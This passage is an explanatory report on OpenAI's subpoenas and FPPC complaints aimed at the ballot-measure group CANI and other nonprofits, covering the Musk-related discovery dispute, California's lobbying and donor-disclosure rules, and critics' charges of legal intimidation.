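In August the court also began to doubt OpenAI's investigation of Musk's bid, which it had earlier allowed. A judge said the court was reconsidering after "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. (Discovery is the stage at which each side can demand evidence.) Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on August 29 a magistrate judge blocked further discovery on the bid and any role Meta had in it, ruling that those questions had to wait. Subpoenas continued after the ruling, and the Future of Life Institute received one on October 2.

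Neither discovery nor the 2026 trial is known to have produced evidence of a tie between Musk and CANI. OpenAI had strong reason to publicize any such evidence it found, so this counts in CANI's favor, but only slightly, because the trial was about Musk's claims against OpenAI and the jury decided only that he had sued too late. EyesOnOpenAI found useful evidence about OpenAI in the trial. In May 2026, it asked California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with the company, according to the Economic Security Project.

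### The lobbying complaint

In July 2025 OpenAI complained to the FPPC, the state's lobbying regulator. O'Leary's complaint accused CANI of hiding ties to Musk and of "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act", California's main law on lobbying and campaign money. The alleged violations concerned lobbying payments that CANI had not disclosed.

An organization that hires a lobbyist in California must register with the state and report every quarter what it paid and which bills it tried to influence. An organization without a lobbyist must still report if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence legislation. CANI had gotten a bill introduced in the legislature, so it was reasonable to ask what that had cost and who had done the work. If volunteers did most of the work, CANI may have had little or nothing to report.

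These reports mostly show how an organization spent its money rather than who provided it. However, a lobbying coalition, which the rules define as ten or more people or organizations that share the cost of a lobbyist, must report what its members paid. CANI is not known to have had ten paying members.

OpenAI could therefore have won its complaint without learning who any of CANI's donors were, and a gift would not have been illegal just because it came from Musk.

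That fall, the FPPC dismissed OpenAI's complaint for lack of evidence of a violation. The dismissal does not establish that CANI had reported everything it should have, and it does not reveal who CANI's donors were.

### The "Tesla Place" clue

Jeffrey Gardner, CANI's chief executive, lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. OpenAI suspected that the company was connected to Tesla, the carmaker Musk runs, and its name was OpenAI's most specific clue of a tie to Musk.

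The San Francisco Standard reported that the company was named after a street, though articles that relay its report disagree about who gave this explanation. The Decoder attributes it to the homeowners, an elderly couple, and quotes them as saying, "We named the company that because the street used to be called Tesla Street." They added that Musk knew nothing about it. Gizmodo instead says Gardner told the Standard that the company took its name from a street where he used to live. The Decoder's version is more likely to be accurate because it quotes the couple directly, while Gizmodo paraphrases.

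Either way, the explanation is the same, and it's believable. People often own a house through a limited liability company named after the address. Someone trying to hide a link to Musk would also be unlikely to put "Tesla" in the name. Even without the explanation, the clue would have shown only who owned Gardner's home, not who paid CANI's bills.

### The complaint about Alexander Oldham

OpenAI filed another complaint with the FPPC in February 2026, mainly against Alexander Oldham, a Bay Area man who had proposed his own AI ballot measures. OpenAI asked the commission to investigate Oldham's connections to the technology industry and questioned whether he was linked to CANI. It also accused CANI of failing to report contributions.

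Oldham filed his measures on December 1, 2025, the same day Poornima Ramarao filed CANI's. According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), he said he had never heard of CANI. He described himself as a "nobody" who had worked for his family's boat charter business. He said he wrote the proposals without lawyers or consultants and used chatbots for help with the legal requirements. He later dropped the measures and blamed pressure from OpenAI.

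The shared filing date is some evidence of a connection, but campaigns aiming for the November 2026 ballot all followed the same official calendar, so some were bound to file close together.

The charge about contributions was potentially more serious, because California requires much more disclosure for ballot measures than for lobbying. A committee that raises $2,000 or more in a year must register and name everyone who gives at least $100. A nonprofit that spends more than $50,000 on campaigns within a year generally has to name the donors whose money it used, even if it also does other work.

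Under the FPPC's rules, a proposal becomes a "measure" only when its supporters start circulating petitions, although they may then have to report earlier spending, such as the cost of drafting. Ramarao could not start circulating petitions before February 4, 2026. So the lack of a report that month might have meant that CANI was hiding donors, or that no report was due yet.

The commission is not known to have ruled on this second complaint.

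### Why CANI could keep its donors private

Most tax-exempt nonprofits in the United States must make their annual federal tax returns public. A group that normally takes in $50,000 or less can instead file a short electronic notice with no financial details. If CANI's tax year is the calendar year, its first return was due in May 2026, or in November with an extension. A full return would show how much CANI raised, but the public version would not have to name Lessig, the Balaji family or anyone else who gave.

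The law protects donors' privacy partly because they can face retaliation. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to reveal its members, who had faced threats and lost jobs when their names became known. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. A state can still require disclosure for a narrower purpose, such as telling voters who is paying for a ballot campaign.

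CANI's silence is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing. But a competitor could use the same privacy to hide its funding of the group, and outsiders would not be able to tell. CANI could have reduced this doubt without naming its donors, for example by having an independent accountant confirm that it had received nothing from Musk, his companies or other rivals of OpenAI.

### Disclosure or intimidation

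O'Leary's case for disclosure went beyond Musk. She told the Standard that some advocacy groups present themselves as disinterested while their funders "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". According to extracts quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI was particularly interested in two billionaire donors, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, because both had invested in Anthropic. The extracts do not link either man to CANI. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of OpenAI, responds that the regulations Moskovitz's money has supported would mostly hurt Anthropic's business as well.

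The general argument is good, and it applies especially to CANI, whose initiative would have restricted OpenAI but not most of its rivals. Voters would have wanted to know if one of those rivals was paying for the campaign. Money can also reach a group indirectly. Shrivastava notes that Encode has received funding from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser. Encode also filed a brief supporting some of his arguments against OpenAI. Neither fact shows that Musk directs Encode, but they explain why a simple denial might not satisfy a suspicious company.

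Critics objected mostly to OpenAI's methods. The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and a form of legal intimidation, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests would have a chilling effect and would be expensive to comply with or fight. He added that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's only employee, said that insurers refused to cover the group after OpenAI subpoenaed it, and that at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

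Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a standard part of litigation. He said Encode's support for Musk in court and its incomplete funding disclosure raised "legitimate questions about what is going on" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). He said OpenAI had subpoenaed the other groups because they also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have Musk's backing.

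That last reason would justify a subpoena to almost any critic. OpenAI subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation even though the foundation's representatives had told the company at a meeting months earlier that they had no relationship with Musk. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money, but OpenAI in effect demanded a list of everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great."

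OpenAI had better grounds for asking about CANI than about most of the other groups, because CANI had sponsored a bill aimed at the company and little was known about who ran the group. A request limited to money from Musk and other competitors would have addressed that concern without exposing every donor or private conversation.

OpenAI itself pledged $10 million to promote a child-safety proposal called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act, and several organizations that supported the effort didn't know the company was paying for it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. At least two withdrew after learning of OpenAI's role, Futurism reports. Their reaction supports O'Leary's point that people judge a campaign differently once they know who is funding it.
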